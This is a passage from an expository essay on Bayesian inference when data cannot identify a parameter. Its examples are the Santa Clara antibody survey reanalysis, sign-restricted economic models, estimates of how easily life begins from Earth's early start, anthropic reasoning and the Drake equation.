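Half the sum is now exactly 1. Because the two priors have the same variance, the sum and the difference are independent, so learning the sum leaves half the difference with its prior mean of 0 and variance of 1/2. Since a is half the sum plus half the difference, its posterior has mean 1 and variance 1/2.

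A reader who saw only the results for a would think that the data had been informative about it, since the estimate moved from 0 to 1 and the variance halved. But if we give a a prior variance of 9 and leave b as it was, the same data give a posterior mean of 1.8 for a and 0.2 for b. For priors centred on zero, the rule is

posterior mean of a = 2 × (variance of a) ÷ (variance of a + variance of b),

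with the prior variances on the right. The data supplied the total of 2, and the prior divided it between a and b.

With the new prior, even a−b moves, from 0 to 1.6, and the quantity that keeps its prior is a−9b. An analyst therefore can't find the problem just by checking whether the posterior for a chosen parameter differs from its prior. Under any prior, though, the data change only the probability of each total a+b, and the distribution of a given that total stays the same.

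Poirier also warned about improper priors. If the priors for a and b are both flat over the whole number line, a has no posterior. The same happened in the captured-tank example when the flat prior had no upper limit.

### Whether this is a difficulty for Bayesians

In 1971 the statistician Dennis Lindley remarked that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". This is true of computation, because a proper prior always leads to a proper posterior. San Martín and González object that users will mistake such a posterior for a finding about the non-identified parameter, when the data have updated only the identified one.

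San Martín and González give an example with three possible parameter values, two of which predict the same data. In terms of coins, suppose a coin comes from one of three mints. Coins from the first land heads half the time, and coins from the second and third land heads a third of the time. The prior probabilities are 50%, 40% and 10%. After a very long run in which a third of the tosses land heads, the second mint has a probability of 80% and the third has 20%. The odds between these two were already 4 to 1 before the first toss, and the tosses didn't change them, so the 80% is not evidence for the second mint over the third. San Martín and González would merge the two into a single possibility and report only that.

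Florens and Simoni are closer to Lindley. They show that data can inform a non-identified parameter if the prior makes it depend on an identified one. For example, the data may identify a + b but not a. If b is probably close to 0, a total of 2 makes values of a near 2 more believable. When the prior variance of b is 1, averaging over that prior gives a factor of 7.4 in favour of a = 2 over a = 0. When the variance is 9, the factor falls to 1.2.

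Whether this counts as learning depends on where the prior for b came from. Someone who has weighed many empty jars and found that they weigh 300 grams, give or take 10, has good evidence from those weighings and the scale that the full jar holds about 400 grams of jam. Someone who guessed the weight of the jar gets an equally precise answer from the same arithmetic, but it is no more reliable than the guess.

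A prior can also identify a parameter by ruling values out. If the prior rules out negative values of a, knowing |a| is enough to determine a. Florens and Simoni find that in some models with infinitely many parameters, an ordinary prior can identify a quantity without ruling values out. In models with a fixed, finite number of parameters, they regard identification through the prior as artificial.

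### The Santa Clara antibody survey

In early April 2020, Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus that causes COVID-19. Fifty people, or 1.5%, tested positive. After adjusting for sex, ethnicity and postal district, the team estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, 50 to 85 times as many people as the reported cases. This implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected. Estimates from areas with outbreaks had been 0.5% to 1%.

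Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the survey. The share of people who test positive depends on three unknowns:

share positive = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate.

Prevalence is the share of people with antibodies, and sensitivity is the share of those people whom the test detects. San Martín and González had used this same equation ten years earlier as an example of non-identification. Very different settings predict that 1.5% will test positive:

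| Prevalence | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 1.5% |
| 1.3% | 80% | 0.5% |
| 1.9% | 80% | 0% |
| 15% | 10% | 0% |

Testing three million residents instead of 3,330 would have determined the share positive almost exactly, but every row of this table would still have fit the data. The survey team needed test results from people whose true antibody status was known. The test had given 2 false positives among 401 people without antibodies and had detected 103 of 122 people with them. Two in 401 suggests a false positive rate of 0.5%. But a test with a rate of 1.5%, enough to explain all 50 positives in the survey, would produce two or fewer false positives in 401 about 6% of the time.

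With flat priors on all three unknowns and these calibration data, Gelman and Carpenter obtained a 95% range of 0 to 1.8% for prevalence. They did not adjust for demographics, because the raw data were unavailable.

The survey team then published a revision that pooled 13 studies of the false positive rate and 3 of sensitivity, assuming the test performed identically everywhere. Another statistician, Will Fithian, showed that the calibration data contradicted this assumption. Gelman and Carpenter let the test's accuracy vary, which required a prior on how much it varied. The 95% range for prevalence was 0 to 16% with a weak prior and 0.1 to 2.1% with a tighter one. The median was 1.6% in both cases.

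The upper limit of 16% seems absurd when only 1.5% tested positive. It arises because three studies are too few to show how much sensitivity varies, so the weak prior allowed for a test that missed more than 90% of the people with antibodies, which nobody believed. Gelman and Carpenter recognised from this result that they knew more than they had put into their prior, which is their reason for using the tighter one. Under the tighter prior, a typical new study would probably find a sensitivity of about 78 to 87%.

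Gelman's earlier blog post, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), gave an interval of 0.3 to 2.4% for the infection rate, compared with the survey team's 0.7 to 1.8%. He attributed most of the extra width to possible differences between laboratories. The lower limit ranges from zero to 0.7% depending on how the analyst treats the test. Gelman and Carpenter concluded that the data were compatible with both the team's original claims and almost no infections, and so were not strong evidence for either.

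The same uncertainty about the test would have mattered much less in a place with more infections. If 20% of people had tested positive and the test's sensitivity had been 80%, a false positive rate between 0 and 1.5% would imply a prevalence between 23.6% and 25%.

### Neutral priors in models of the economy

Even unlimited data may only narrow a parameter to a range. The parameter is then partly identified, and the range is its identified set. If the antibody test's sensitivity was 80% and its false positive rate could be anything up to 1.5%, unlimited testing would have shown only that prevalence was between 0 and 1.9%.

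Economists often face this problem when estimating the effects of shocks, such as an unexpected rise in interest rates. They usually use a structural vector autoregression, a model in which several economic series depend on their own past values and on current shocks. The data show how the series move together but not which shock moved them.

*Uncertain Identification* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella, 2017) gives a small example with employment and wages. Shocks to labour demand and labour supply can each affect both series, so there are four unknown effects. The data provide only three numbers: the variances of employment growth and wage growth, and their covariance. Economists can narrow the possibilities with sign restrictions, which here require that when wages rise, employers want fewer workers and more people want to work.

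Suppose that employment growth has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and is uncorrelated with wage growth. The formula in *Uncertain Identification* then implies that a typical demand shock raises employment by between 0 and 1 point, a range that even unlimited data could not narrow. The effect is 0 if supply shocks cause all the variation in employment and 1 point if demand shocks do.

To get a single posterior, economists commonly use a prior that is uniform over rotations, which turn one solution into another that fits the data equally well. With two shocks, a rotation is an angle. Here it lies between 0 and 90 degrees, and the effect of a demand shock on employment is the cosine of the angle. A flat prior on the angle gives a 29% chance that the effect is above 0.9 and only a 6% chance that it is below 0.1, and these probabilities stay the same however much data we collect.

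Baumeister and Hamilton (2015) warned in *Sign Restrictions, Structural Vector Autoregressions, and Useful Prior Information* that the supposedly neutral uniform prior over rotations can produce conclusions that seem informative but come from the prior itself. Even the shape of this prior varies with the number of series in the model. With three series and no sign restrictions, it makes all sizes of immediate effect equally probable, but with four or more it favours small ones. Baumeister and Hamilton prefer to put explicit priors on the economic quantities themselves, where other economists can examine them.

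Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Waggoner (2025) defend the usual prior in *Uniform Priors for Impulse Responses*. They prove that when economists want conclusions about all the effects jointly, a uniform prior over rotations is necessary and sufficient for a uniform joint prior. In the employment example, the effects of the demand and supply shocks on employment are the two coordinates of a point on a quarter circle. The usual prior assigns equal probability to arcs of equal length, although neither coordinate is uniform on its own. In a 2023 draft, Arias and colleagues added that the priors on individual effects typically do not drive the posteriors, unless the analyst treats the quantities that the data determine, such as the variances, as given.

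The proof gives economists a good reason to choose this prior if they want to treat all equivalent solutions alike. But they are still choosing what the prior should be uniform over, as with the choice between climate sensitivity and the feedback parameter. The point in the draft also weakens as data accumulate. With a large sample, the analyst knows the variances almost exactly, and the posterior for each effect approaches the shape the prior gave it for those variances.

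### Reporting the range

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, propose avoiding this choice by dividing the prior into two parts. The first covers the quantities that the data inform, such as a+b or the variances, and Bayes' rule revises it. The second covers everything else, given those quantities, and no data can revise it. They keep a single prior for the first part and use every possible prior for the second.

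The calculation adds only one step to an ordinary Bayesian analysis. A computer draws values of the informed quantities from their posterior as usual, then finds the lowest and highest values of the parameter compatible with each draw and any restrictions. Averaging the lowest values and the highest values separately gives the two ends of the range of posterior means. A robust 90% range is the shortest interval that contains the whole span from lowest to highest in 90% of the draws. It has at least 90% posterior probability whichever prior the analyst chooses for the second part.

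If a+b is 2 and there are no other restrictions, a could be any number under this method. If a and b are weights and can't be negative, a lies between 0 and 2. Walley's range never narrowed when the set included priors of unlimited strength. Giacomini and Kitagawa can allow every prior for the second part and still learn from the data, because they use a single prior for the first part and update it in the usual way. When the identified set is an interval, the range of posterior means converges to it as data accumulate.

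With enough data, an ordinary Bayesian interval lies inside the identified set, and so excludes values that the data can't rule out. In the employment example, the central 90% interval with unlimited data runs from 0.08 to 0.997. This excludes the possibility that demand shocks have no effect on employment, although that possibility fits the data perfectly.

Giacomini and Kitagawa applied both methods to quarterly American data from 1965 to 2006 on interest rates, output, inflation and the money supply. They asked how an unexpected tightening of monetary policy changes output. The table gives the percentage change in output after ten quarters under three sets of restrictions. The sign restrictions require that for two quarters after the tightening, interest rates do not fall and neither inflation nor the money supply rises.

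| Restrictions | Ordinary 90% range | Range of posterior means | Robust 90% range | Minimum probability that output falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs only | −0.43 to 0.14 | −0.42 to 0.25 | −0.62 to 0.47 | 1% |
| Signs, and no immediate effect on output | −0.43 to 0.14 | −0.38 to 0.17 | −0.57 to 0.39 | 7% |
| Signs, and no immediate or long-run effect on output | −0.40 to −0.01 | −0.29 to −0.08 | −0.50 to 0.13 | 75% |

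With sign restrictions alone, the ordinary range is about half as wide as the robust one, and the difference comes entirely from the uniform prior over rotations. In the last row, the ordinary range excludes zero, which would lead many economists to conclude that output falls, but the robust range includes zero. Even so, every prior on the non-identified part gives at least a 75% probability that output falls, which is useful to anyone who accepts the restrictions.

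The method can also give ranges too wide to guide a decision. Giacomini and Kitagawa reply that policymakers learn from a wide range how much they don't know, and that it may prompt researchers to look for more restrictions they can defend. Using every prior may also discard knowledge that economists have. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig look for a compromise between one prior and all of them in *Estimation under Ambiguity* (2019).

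Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella offer another compromise for cases where a doubtful assumption would fully identify the parameter. They give the assumption a probability, then average the single answer it produces with the range that remains without it. One can also run the calculation backwards to find how much confidence in the assumption a given conclusion requires. In a standard monetary model, an economist can conclude that output falls after a tightening of monetary policy only if they were already more than 89% sure that prices do not react to the tightening immediately.

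## Inferring from a single case: how easily life begins

Earth probably had oceans by 4.4 billion years ago, and the oldest generally accepted fossils are about 3.5 billion years old. Disputed chemical traces of life date back to 4.1 billion years ago. Many scientists have concluded from this early start that life begins easily wherever conditions resemble those of the young Earth. Examining a few thousand such planets would test the idea directly, but the only planet we know to have life is our own.

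### A lottery with one known winner

Lineweaver and Davis (2002), in *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life is Common...?*, compared planets to gamblers who buy a lottery ticket every day. A gambler who wins within three days has probably entered a lottery with good odds. Planets with life are the gamblers who have won at least once, and Earth is a gambler chosen at random from that group who happened to win early.

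Lineweaver and Davis estimated how early life began by subtraction. The Earth is 4.57 billion years old. Giant impacts probably prevented life for the first 0.5 billion years, give or take 0.4 billion, and life has existed for about 4 billion. This leaves roughly 100 million years for life to begin, and at most about 600 million. Let q be the chance that life begins on an Earth-like planet within a 600-million-year window. If q is 30%, then 93% of these planets have life by the time they reach Earth's present age, and on 32% of those it began in the first window. If q is 3%, far fewer planets have life, and on only 14% of those it began in the first window. An early start is therefore some evidence for a large q.

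It can't be strong evidence, though. If q were one in a billion, almost no planets would have life, but life would still have begun in the first window on about one in eight of the planets that had it.

Lineweaver and Davis nevertheless concluded with 95% confidence that life begins on more than 13% of Earth-like planets older than about a billion years. For this figure they assumed that life could have taken up to two windows to begin. The likelihood is the chance of an origin in the first window, given that there was one in the first two:

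likelihood = q ÷ [1 − (1−q)²] = 1 ÷ (2−q).

This rises from 1/2 when q is close to 0 to 1 when q is 1, so the early start can't change the odds between any two values of q by more than a factor of 2. Most of the confidence came from a flat prior on q. Before any data, that prior gives a 95% probability that q is above 5%, and so that the chance of life over two windows is above 9.75%. The evidence from Earth raised that lower limit to 13%.

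Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, traced the conclusion to this flat prior. It makes a q between 0 and 2% no more plausible than one between 49% and 51%, and gives almost no probability to values as small as one in a million. If we instead use a log-uniform prior on q with a lower limit of one in 100 billion, and keep the same likelihood, the probability that life begins on fewer than 13% of planets is 87%, compared with 5% under the flat prior.

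Brewer's own model uses μ, the average time life takes to begin, and assumes that life began on Earth 250 million years after conditions became suitable. The best-supported value of μ is also about 250 million years, but it makes the data only about six times as probable as an unlimited μ does. With a log-uniform prior on μ and no upper limit, there is no posterior, as with the captured tank under a flat prior. Brewer concluded that life may have begun only once in the history of the universe, in which case its early start on Earth would be moderately lucky.

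### Why observers may see an early start anyway

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when only some outcomes could have been observed. On Earth, people appeared about 4 billion years after life began. If evolution usually needs that long to produce observers, a planet of Earth's age where life began late would not have any yet. The planets with observers would mostly be those where life began early, even if life rarely begins at all.

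The physicist Brandon Carter developed this argument using what he called hard steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), a step is hard if its average waiting time is much longer than the time available. Most planets never complete even one hard step. On the few that complete all of them, the dates of the steps resemble points scattered uniformly at random over the available time. With n hard steps, the first happens on average 1/(n+1) of the way through that time, and the last n/(n+1).

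If life's origin was the first of several hard steps, observers should expect to find that it happened early. With two or more hard steps, the most likely time for the first is the very beginning. With five in 5.3 billion years, the first takes about 0.9 billion years on average, however improbable it was.

Flambaum (2003), in *Comment on "Does the rapid appearance of life on Earth..."*, made a similar objection to Lineweaver and Davis. Flambaum compared the time life took to begin with the time it has existed, and inferred about ten crucial steps between the first organisms and humans. On this view, a rapid start is evidence about the number of later steps but provides hardly any evidence about other planets.

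In their reply, *On the Non-observability of Recent Biogenesis* (2003), Lineweaver and Davis agreed that life could not have begun recently but denied that it had to begin quickly. If it had begun a billion years later, they argued, people would have evolved a billion years later, on an older Earth. The planet should stay habitable for another 2 billion years, give or take 1 billion, so there was time for such a delay. They admitted that this argument did not entirely convince them either, which is why they had allowed only two windows for the 13% figure. They agreed that little follows from the early start if there was time for only one window.

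Lineweaver and Davis also used the economist Robin Hanson's result that the time left after the last hard step should be about as long as a hard step took. Life took about 0.1 billion years to begin, a twentieth of the time left, which suggests that its origin was not a hard step. But the errors are so large that the time left could be anywhere from 2 to a few million times as long as life took to begin, and they called this evidence marginal.

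### A likelihood that is flat at both ends

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, include the selection effect in the likelihood. Let r be the average number of times life begins per billion years on a suitable planet. If r is constant and origins happen at random, the chance of no origin in time t is e^(−rt), and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−rt).

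The calculation needs two lengths of time, both counted from when Earth became habitable. Δt₁ is the time until the earliest evidence of life. Δt₂ is the longest that life could have taken to begin and still leave time for people to evolve by now. Nobody would be here to ask if life had begun after Δt₂, so we consider only the planets where it began before then. The likelihood is the fraction of those planets on which life began as early as it did here:

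likelihood = [1 − e^(−rΔt₁)] ÷ [1 − e^(−rΔt₂)].

When x is small, 1 − e^(−x) is nearly equal to x. At very low rates, the likelihood is therefore Δt₁/Δt₂, whatever the rate. At very high rates both brackets are nearly 1, so the likelihood is 1. It rises steadily in between, and no Bayes factor between two rates can exceed

Δt₂ ÷ Δt₁.

Spiegel and Turner calculated this cap for several scenarios. The last column of the table shows the highest probability a high-rate hypothesis could reach if it started at 50%.

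| Scenario | Δt₁ (billion years) | Δt₂ (billion years) | Cap on the Bayes factor | 50% becomes at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 53% |
| Optimistic | 0.20 | 3.00 | 15 | 94% |
| Hypothetical | 0.01 | 3.00 | 300 | 99.7% |

In the conservative scenario, either evolution needs at least 3.1 billion years to produce people, or conditions suit the origin of life only while a planet is young. In the optimistic scenario, evolution needs only 1 billion years. In the hypothetical scenario, life begins within 10 million years, though Spiegel and Turner knew of no direct evidence for this. Someone who started at 1,000 to 1 against a high rate would still think it unlikely, even at the cap of 300.

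At low rates, the likelihood stays flat however far the rate falls, so we can't use life's early start on Earth to distinguish a rate of one origin per trillion years from a rate so low that life begins once in the observable universe. The likelihood is also nearly flat at high rates, because life would begin within 200 million years almost as reliably at 100 origins per billion years as at 1,000.

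Spiegel and Turner treated the origin of life as a single random event with the same rate on every Earth-like planet, although it was probably a long chain of chemical steps. If the rate differs between planets, observers will tend to live on planets where it is high, so Earth's rate will be a poor guide to the rate on an average planet.

### Three priors

The table below uses the optimistic scenario with three priors from Spiegel and Turner's paper. The log-uniform prior runs from 0.001 to 1,000 origins per billion years. The last prior is flat on the average waiting time, 1/r, over the same range.

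| Prior | Chance that r is below 1, before the data | After the data |
|---|---|---|
| Flat on r, 0 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Log-uniform on r | 50% | 9% |
| Flat on 1/r | 99.9% | 99.4% |

Spiegel and Turner report 12% for the log-uniform prior, but their stated inputs give about 9%. Even before seeing the data, we would be practically certain that life begins quickly if we used a flat prior on r, and practically certain that it doesn't if we used a flat prior on 1/r. Lineweaver and Davis's flat prior on q behaves like a flat prior on r when q is small.

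The evidence has a visible effect only under the log-uniform prior, which Spiegel and Turner preferred because they did not know even the order of magnitude of r. But the result depends on the prior's lower limit, and we cannot determine that limit from anything observed on Earth. If we lower it from 0.001 to 10⁻¹¹, which corresponds roughly to life beginning once in our galaxy, the chance that r is below 1 rises from 9% to 24%. With a limit of 10⁻²², or about once in the observable universe, the chance is 38%.

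### Comparing fast origins with slow ones

Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, gave the evolution of intelligence its own unknown rate, whereas Spiegel and Turner had fixed the minimum time it needs. To avoid needing a prior on the rates, he also compared the extremes of very fast and very slow origins instead of estimating r.

Let T be the time Earth is habitable for creatures like us, from the first oceans until rising heat from the Sun ends plant life. Kipping used 5.304 billion years, of which 0.9 billion are still to come. Let t be the time from the first oceans to the earliest evidence of life. We know only that life began during t, so the time from life's origin to intelligence is uncertain by up to t.

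Suppose life and intelligence are both slow to arise. On the rare planets where both arise in time, every pair of waiting times that adds up to less than T is equally likely. If we plot one waiting time against the other, these pairs fill a triangle of area T²/2. The pairs that match Earth's history fill a square of area t², so their probability is 2t²/T².

Now suppose that life begins almost at once and only intelligence is slow. The wait for intelligence is then equally likely to have any length up to T, and the probability that it matches Earth's history is t/T. The Bayes factor for a fast origin over a slow one is the ratio of these two probabilities:

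(t/T) ÷ (2t²/T²) = T ÷ (2t).

If intelligence usually evolved very quickly, it would not have taken 4 billion years here, so Kipping could set that possibility aside. Moderate rates for intelligence make the factor larger, which makes T/(2t) a minimum within this model. The factor grows as researchers find older evidence of life:

| Earliest evidence of life | Age (billion years) | t (billion years) | Bayes factor |
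|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils, Australia | 3.465 | 0.939 | 2.8 |
| Layered structures, Greenland | 3.7 | 0.704 | 3.8 |
| Carbon in zircon crystals (disputed) | 4.1 | 0.304 | 8.7 |
| Last common ancestor of all living things | 4.2 | 0.204 | 13.0 |

The last row comes from Kipping's *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025). Biologists had estimated the date of the last common ancestor by comparing genes that duplicated before it lived, using fossils and isotope records to calibrate the rate of change. With their date, the factor is 5.304 ÷ (2 × 0.204), or about 13, which is above the conventional threshold of 10 for strong evidence. Kipping found that the factor stays above 11 however much longer the biosphere lasts. It would be at least 10.4 even if an unknown civilisation had already existed 350 million years ago.

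The result is more sensitive to the date of the common ancestor. The 95% range for that date is 4.09 to 4.33 billion years ago, and the younger end gives a factor of 8.4. Kipping gives a 68% range of 9.9 to 18.4 for the factor and warns that the date is a recent estimate that may not stand up to scrutiny.

The comparison also leaves out everything between its two extremes. Kipping's likelihood can be worked out for intermediate rates as well, with t at 0.204 and intelligence slow:

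| Average wait for life to begin | Chance that it begins within 5.3 billion years | Bayes factor over an extremely slow origin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion years | 41% | 1.2 |
| 1 billion years | 99.5% | 3.0 |
| 100 million years | almost 100% | 11.5 |
| Close to zero | 100% | 13.0 |

If life took a billion years on average to begin, almost every planet that stayed habitable as long as Earth would have life. Yet the evidence favours such an origin over an extremely slow one by a factor of only 3. The factor of 13 applies to origins that usually take much less than 200 million years, and life could be common without beginning that quickly.

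Kipping also assumes that intelligence needs just one random step, which could by luck have followed soon after life began. If it needed several hard steps, observers would exist only on planets where life had started early enough to leave time for those steps. Repeating Kipping's calculation with n hard steps, including the origin of life, gives a factor of T/(nt), and Kipping's formula is the case n = 2. With five steps, as in the title of Carter's paper, the factor falls to 5.2, and with Flambaum's ten steps after the origin of life it falls to 2.4. If intelligence always took exactly 4.2 billion years to evolve, life would have had to begin within the first 1.1 billion years, and the factor would be 5.4. All three factors are well below Kipping's minimum because that minimum covers every rate for a single step but not other ways intelligence might evolve.

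Avoiding a prior on the rates doesn't remove the need for prior odds. With a factor of 13, someone who thought fast and slow origins equally probable would now give a fast one a probability of 93%. A chemist who put the odds of a fast origin at 1 to 1,000, because the necessary reactions looked so improbable, would reach only 1.3%. If they accept Kipping's model, both can use his result to update their own odds, which is more useful than a posterior from a prior that neither holds. He also points out that the result applies only to planets with conditions like Earth's, which may be rare.

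### Whether life on Earth is itself evidence

Everyone so far agrees that the mere existence of life on Earth tells us almost nothing about how easily life begins, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet without it. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, rejects this. Carter assigned life on Earth a probability of 1, whether or not life begins easily, because we know it happened. Whitmire replies that by this reasoning nothing we already know could be evidence. When a coin has landed heads three times, we judge whether it is fair by the probability that three heads had before the tosses. Whitmire argues that we should likewise use the probability that life on Earth had before it began.

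Whitmire then argues that the average wait for life depends on chemistry, while the time a planet stays habitable depends mainly on its star. Two times that depend on different physics are unlikely to be similar, so the wait should be either much shorter than the habitable time or much longer. As a check, he found that only 38 of about 3,000 radioactive half-lives are within a factor of ten of one year. If the wait is much shorter, life on Earth had a probability of about 1. If it is much longer, Whitmire takes the probability to be below 1/10. The Bayes factor for an easy origin is then more than 10, which turns even prior odds into a probability above 91%.

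The size of the factor comes from the choice of 1/10. Whitmire is right that old evidence can count, but the coin example leaves out the selection effect. The person who tossed the coin would also have been there to see tails, but nobody would be on Earth to record that life had failed to begin. Similarly, a reporter who interviews only lottery winners can't work out the odds of winning from one guest's win. Whitmire accepts that the early date of life on Earth is subject to selection.

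### What each likelihood leaves out

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, show what the disagreement depends on by dividing the evidence of an imagined observer, Alice, into two parts. The first is that somebody with exactly her memories exists. The second is that, out of all the observers in the universe, she is the one doing the analysis, as if someone had picked her at random.

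The statistician Radford Neal proposed using as evidence only the fact that somebody with Alice's memories exists. Such a person has more chances to exist if more planets have life, so the likelihood is proportional to the chance of life on each planet. This turns a log-uniform prior on that chance into a flat posterior. Alice could then be 99.9% sure that life begins on more than one in a thousand suitable planets, even if she had spent her whole life in a cell and never studied a planet.

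Brewer and colleagues consider this conclusion inappropriate. If Alice is also a random pick, her chance of being picked falls as the number of observers rises, and the two effects cancel. What remains is the probability that observers exist anywhere. If each of N planets has a chance p of producing observers, this is

1 − (1−p)^N.

With a million planets, the probability that the universe contains at least one observer is practically 1 whether p is 1/10 or 1/1,000. So on this approach, Whitmire's factor of 10 disappears, and Alice's existence is evidence only against values of p so low that the universe would probably contain no observers.

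Brewer and colleagues then add the dates. Let A be Earth's present age, t the time life took to begin, and T the time for which a planet can support life. In a simple model, the likelihood for the rate r has three factors:

- the existence of any observers, 1 − e^(−NrT);
- the present date, [1 − e^(−rA)] ÷ [1 − e^(−rT)];
- the date when life began, r × e^(−rt) ÷ [1 − e^(−rA)].

Brewer's 2008 likelihood contains only the factor for the date when life began. Kipping's, in simplified form, also includes the factor for the present date. Neither is wrong, because they treat different parts of the evidence as already known, and any part left out of the likelihood should be in the prior. With t at 0.5 billion years, A at 4.5 and T at 10, the date of life's origin favours the best rate over an extremely low one by a factor of 3.3. Including the present date raises this to 7.4, because life beginning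 in the first half of the time available is some evidence for a fast origin.

The factor for the existence of observers matters only when the rate is so low that life would probably not begin on any of the N planets. Low rates above that point have a likelihood that is small but far from zero, so Brewer and colleagues conclude that life's early start on Earth doesn't rule out pessimistic views about life elsewhere. Their derivation assumes that every planet with life has the same number of observers, regardless of when life began there, which they accept may be unrealistic.

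The Doomsday argument also treats oneself as a random pick, this time to estimate how many humans will ever live. About 50 billion were born before the people alive today. If we are a random sample from all N humans, past and future, the chance of having any particular birth rank is 1/N, the same likelihood as for the captured tank. Our birth rank therefore raises the odds of a total of 100 billion humans, relative to 100 trillion, by a factor of 1,000. The case for a short future comes entirely from this sampling assumption. Under Neal's approach, by contrast, our birth rank rules out totals below 50 billion but does not favour any larger total over another.

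Norton objected that no known process places observers at random in history. Brewer and colleagues reply that no such process is necessary, just as someone can give three closed doors equal probability without believing that a random device put the prize behind one of them. They also accept the odd result that the last survivor of a disaster, knowing that nobody came afterwards, should take this as evidence that few people had lived before. They answer that any Bayesian model will mislead some people whose data are unusual. That is true, but it gives no independent reason to treat ourselves as a random sample. In the origin-of-life problem, this assumption mostly cancels an inference from our existence, while in the Doomsday argument the conclusion comes entirely from it.

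### What a second case would add

We had to find ourselves on a planet with life, but we did not have to find life on Mars as well. Spiegel and Turner worked out what would follow if researchers found that life had begun there independently within about half a billion years. Assuming that Mars and Earth share the same rate, the likelihood from Earth gains an extra factor of

1 − e^(−0.5r).

This goes to zero as r does, so the flat part at low rates disappears. The chance that r is below 1 falls from 9% to about 1% with the log-uniform prior that stops at 0.001, and from 38% to about 1% with the prior that stops at 10⁻²². A second origin would therefore settle much of the dispute about where the prior should stop.

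This works only if the origins are independent, and meteorites may have carried life between Mars and Earth. Life on a planet around another star would be safer evidence. Suppose astronomers picked such a planet that had been Earth-like for 5 billion years and found life on it. The probability of that result is 39% if life begins at a rate of 0.1 origins per billion years, and one in 20 billion if the rate is 10⁻¹¹. The Bayes factor is about 8 billion, while the Bayes factor from Earth's early start is at most 15 in the optimistic scenario.

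Chen and Kipping (2018), in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective*, compared how much researchers could learn from older fossils, failed attempts to create life in a laboratory, and a survey of other planets. They used a log-uniform prior on r and measured the information gained as the relative entropy of the new posterior with respect to the old one.

Older fossils can strengthen the case against low rates, but they can't show that a rate is too high, because life may have begun long before the oldest trace of it. They also add almost no information once t is much shorter than the average wait at the highest rate the prior allows. For example, if that rate is 1 per billion years, moving the earliest known life from 1 billion years after the first oceans to 1 million years after them adds practically no information.

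Failed laboratory experiments, by contrast, lower the highest plausible rate. Over the ranges that Chen and Kipping simulated, these experiments generally provided more information than older fossils. But they too provide little information while the highest rate allowed is still far above 1/t, and it is hard to know how much of the early Earth a set of flasks represents. Chen and Kipping left successful experiments out of the comparison because creating life repeatedly in a laboratory would be far more informative than any of the results they considered.

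Only the survey could give a measurement with limits on both sides. If 30% of the planets had life after 5 billion years, the best estimate of r would be about 0.07 per billion years, and the range around it would narrow as astronomers examined more planets. How much they learned would depend on their prior. If its lower limit is 0.001, the early start on Earth already makes life look likely on nearly every similar planet, so finding it on all of them would add little, whereas the same result would be much more surprising with a lower limit of 10⁻²². If astronomers could reliably detect life and found none on 1,000 Earth-like planets, the rule of three would put the chance of life on each below about 0.3%, without needing a prior.

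## Multiplying uncertain guesses: the Drake equation

The origin of life is only one step towards a civilisation that astronomers could detect. In 1961 the American astronomer Frank Drake wrote the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy as a product of seven factors:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. Life begins on a fraction f_l of habitable planets, intelligence evolves on a fraction f_i of the planets with life, and a fraction f_c of intelligent species become detectable, each for L years on average. *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (Prantzos, 2013) lists early estimates of N that range from fewer than 100 to 2 million. The high estimates are hard to reconcile with the absence of any sign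 of other civilisations. This conflict is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was.

### One unknown fraction

Astronomers can now estimate the first three factors, and Prantzos multiplies them to get about one new habitable planet every ten years. Nobody has measured the other four. If we suppose that civilisations stay detectable for 10 million years on average, the equation becomes

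N = 1,000,000 × f,

where f is the fraction of habitable planets that produce a detectable civilisation. Suppose we know only that f lies somewhere between 10⁻¹² and 1, and give it a log-uniform prior. The mean of f is then 1 ÷ ln(10¹²), or 0.036, so the mean of N is about 36,000. But N is below 1 whenever f is below 10⁻⁶, and half of the prior lies there.

| Lower limit of f | Mean of N | Median of N | Chance that N is below 1 |
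|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 54,000 | 100 | 25% |
| 10⁻¹² | 36,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 14,000 | one in a billion | 80% |

With the limit at 10⁻¹², about nine-tenths of the mean comes from values of f above 0.1, which have only a twelfth of the probability. Someone who looked only at the mean would expect 36,000 civilisations and be very surprised to find none, although the same prior gives about even odds of finding none. The blog review *SSC Journal Club* (2018) illustrates this with a coin toss that decides between billions of civilisations and none, so that the average is in the billions even though half of the tosses give none.

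The table also shows how much the prior's lower limit matters. Lowering it from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³⁰ raises the chance of a nearly empty galaxy from 25% to 80%, and neither limit is based on observation. The mean falls by less than a factor of four, so looking at the mean alone would hardly reveal the change.

In *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence), Kipping and Lewis (2024) stress that N is an average over time, not an exact count, so when N is 1 there is a 37% chance that no civilisation exists at a given moment. The distinction matters little when the prior covers many powers of ten. With the limit at 10⁻¹², the chance of no civilisations is 48%, and the chance that N is below 1 is 50%.

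### Several unknown factors

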